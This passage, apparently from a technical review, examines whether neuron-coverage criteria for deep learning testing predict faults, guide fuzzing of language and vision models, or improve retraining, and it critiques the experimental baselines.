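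Ren and colleagues' second test avoids this dispute, because a set with two classes is clearly more varied than a set with one. But a tester with labelled data can count the classes instead of measuring coverage. Coverage is more useful for unlabelled data, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts to label when people can label only a few.

### The case for NLC and causal criteria

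Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to answer earlier criticism of coverage criteria. Thresholds discard most of the information in a neuron's output, and counting neurons one at a time ignores how they vary together. NLC uses no threshold and accounts for how neurons vary together. In their experiments, it ranked test suites and guided mutation better than older criteria did.

Kim and colleagues accept the design of the mutation experiment but object to the rankings. One ranking compared 1,000 test images, given adversarial changes too weak to alter the label, with the full set of 10,000 ordinary images. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the altered images should score lower because there were fewer of them and none failed. Only NLC ranked them that way. Kim and colleagues argue that such changes move images towards the network's decision boundary, where they may expose faults that ordinary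 images miss.

To check, Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that plants typical developer mistakes, to make 101 faulty networks for CIFAR-10. Ordinary test images exposed 44 and the perturbed images exposed 46, a difference too small to show that the perturbed images are better. They do not state how many perturbed images they used, although the original argument relied partly on that set being a tenth of the size. Their result still shows that a suite with no misclassified inputs can reveal about as many planted faults as ordinary test images.

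NLC also has practical problems. One is that NLC+ scores depend on the order of the inputs. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Another is that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they measured. A difference of a few per cent between two such scores therefore means little, and a high score is not evidence that the tests exercised the whole network.

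Plain NLC fell on language models every time Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to the original ones. Neither version of NLC reliably distinguished adversarial texts from noise.

Causality-aware coverage did better. It passed every diversity and class-balance test, and it was one of the four settings that separated adversarial texts from noise in all three designs. But its values were very small, rising on Llama-2 from 1.7% to between 2.3% and 2.5% when Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts. Boundary coverage also passed every diversity and class-balance test, without using a causal graph.

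Input distribution coverage, which doesn't measure neurons, also looks promising. It counts combinations of features in a VAE's latent space, and Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. If they are right, covering the range of possible inputs may matter more than covering the network's internal states.

### Adequacy is not a count of faults

Defenders of coverage can reply that these experiments set too high a standard for it. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program has lower coverage than a thorough suite that finds no faults, but testers do not conclude from this that the suite is worse or that coverage is useless. Kim and colleagues argue similarly that a suite for a neural network made only of edge cases may find many faults but leave ordinary behaviour untested.

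This is a good reason not to expect the suite with the most adversarial examples to have the highest coverage. It also explains why low coverage can be informative. A suite that covers far less than the network's ordinary test data under the same criterion probably leaves out whole kinds of input.

But the reply does not show that high coverage means a low risk of faults. An adequate suite is valuable because it should miss fewer faults than an inadequate one, and that claim also needs evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of suites, each containing the previous one, and measuring how a criterion changes as the suites get stronger. They also recommend testing criteria on faults that developers actually make, such as coding errors and badly chosen training settings, because almost all existing work uses adversarial examples. No comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists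 yet, so researchers have to use planted faults for now.

### How much guidance adds to a search

Coverage could still help direct a search, even if it is a poor way to grade the result. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. One search mutated texts at random, while the others also kept mutants that raised coverage and mutated them again.

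| Feedback | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Boundary coverage, upper end only | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The paper gives two figures for the improvement, 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. Only the first matches the results in its tables. Guiding the search with all three criteria raised the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial texts. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 adversarial texts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

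The search with all three criteria found 29% more adversarial texts than the unguided search, but it also took longer, so the experiment does not show that guidance saves time. If the reported times are for whole runs, the unguided search should have taken no longer than the 97 seconds of the search with neuron coverage, since it did less work. It would then have found at least 16 adversarial texts per second, compared with fewer than 8 for the search with all three criteria. If the 265 seconds reported for all three criteria are an addition to the time for mutation, the unguided search would still find more adversarial texts in the same time, unless its own run took longer than about 15 minutes.

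For translation and summarisation, the researchers measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. The drop was 7.11% with random mutation and 10.65% with all three criteria. Guided runs took between 36 minutes and more than two hours.

### What else can explain a difference

Four other factors can make coverage look more useful than it is. Suite size is the easiest to overlook. When Ren and colleagues doubled a set of texts from one class, without adding a new class, BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5%. A suite may therefore have 8 points more coverage than another only because it is larger.

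Ren and colleagues' unguided search mutated the original texts, while the guided searches could mutate the same text several times. Some of the 456 extra adversarial texts may therefore come from heavier editing rather than from coverage guidance. As with DeepHunter, a control that kept random mutants for further mutation at the same rate as the guided searches would separate the two effects.

Invalid inputs can raise the failure count without revealing any fault. If a mutation changes "not guilty" to "guilty" in a sentence to be translated, the old reference translation no longer fits, and BLEU falls even if the model translates the new sentence perfectly. Invalid inputs can also raise coverage, as DeepXplore's invalid digits did, so coverage and the failure count may rise together for a reason unrelated to the network's quality.

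Finally, many failures can have one cause. In Usman and colleagues' backdoor experiment, replacing 100 clean images with triggered ones lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, or roughly 90 images out of 1,000. The same white square caused all of these extra failures. On average, 65 of the 100 triggered images also pushed the same neuron beyond its training range, so they repeated each other's coverage. A developer needs only one of these failures to find the fault, so a method that finds ten unrelated failures may be more useful than one that finds 90 with the same cause.

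### Baselines for a fair comparison

Showing that coverage guidance finds more failures requires a comparison with unguided mutation using the same seeds, mutations, distance limit and running time. Running time must match, not just the number of inputs, because an unguided search can spend the time saved on recording coverage on more mutants. Ren and colleagues' guided search with all three criteria found as many adversarial texts in 10,000 attempts as random mutation would find in about 12,900. Guidance therefore finds more in the same time only if making and checking the extra 2,900 mutants takes longer than recording the coverage of 10,000.

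The second baseline is a strong gradient attack within the same radius. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the network's error and returns it to the norm ball after each step. An attack with 40 steps, at about three network runs per step, takes about as much computation as testing 120 mutants. On 1,000 seeds, the comparison would give each method 120,000 network runs and count the seeds for which it finds at least one valid failure.

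PGD is a demanding baseline because it searches directly for a wrong label, while a fuzzer searches for new neuron behaviour that may lead to one. Small gradient steps do not produce words, so for text, dedicated attacks can replace PGD. Ren and colleagues used three such attacks to build their adversarial sets but did not compare them with the guided search.

Coverage guidance is more likely to help find faults when a gradient attack has no useful gradient to follow, as in TensorFuzz's search for numerical errors. In such cases, the most important comparison is with unguided search.

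### Retraining on the generated tests

Developers often add failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether coverage helps to choose those inputs. They trained YOLOv3, an object detector, to find people in 10,000 photographs of crowds, and searched another 5,000 for failures. An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's average precision on it was at most 60% of its precision on the original, or 30% in a stricter setting.

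They retrained 20 detectors, half on failures with natural changes such as dimming, blurring and cropping, and half on failures produced by an adversarial attack. In each group, they retrained eight detectors only on failures with higher coverage than the original image, and two on failures regardless of coverage. The table gives the average gain in precision over the original detector.

| Test images | Natural changes: coverage required | Natural changes: not required | Adversarial changes: coverage required | Adversarial changes: not required |
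|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.29% | 25.93% | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% | 35.93% | 36.38% |
| Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% | 63.50% | 67.19% |

Requiring higher coverage gave a smaller gain in five of the six comparisons, so nothing in the results suggests that it helps. But the results are not strong evidence that it does harm. The two detectors trained on natural changes without the requirement gained 58.34% and 68.58% on adversarial images, and that gap is much larger than the differences of three or four points being compared. The requirement also excludes some failures, which may have left the detectors trained with it fewer images to learn from.

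Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a simpler use of coverage than most fuzzers make. They compared each altered image's coverage with that of its original, not with that of the whole test suite. An altered image could therefore qualify by activating more neurons than its original, even if earlier tests had already activated all those neurons.

Retraining clearly improved the detectors, but the cause is less certain. In the runs with natural changes, the researchers added the original photograph along with each failing copy, so the new training data also included ordinary photographs that the first detector had not been trained on. These photographs may explain part of the 26% gain on clean images. Retraining on the same number of unaltered photographs would have shown how much.

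Results on other networks also give little reason to think that higher coverage helps. Dong and colleagues found that networks with higher coverage after retraining had not necessarily become more robust. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, failures found by the coverage-guided fuzzer ADAPT improved networks less than failures found by RobOT or Clover, which are not guided by coverage.

A developer who wants a more robust network should therefore compare retraining on coverage-guided tests with retraining on the same number of PGD examples, generated from the same seeds and within the same radius. The developer should then test both networks with an attack that was not used to generate either training set, because a network that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another.
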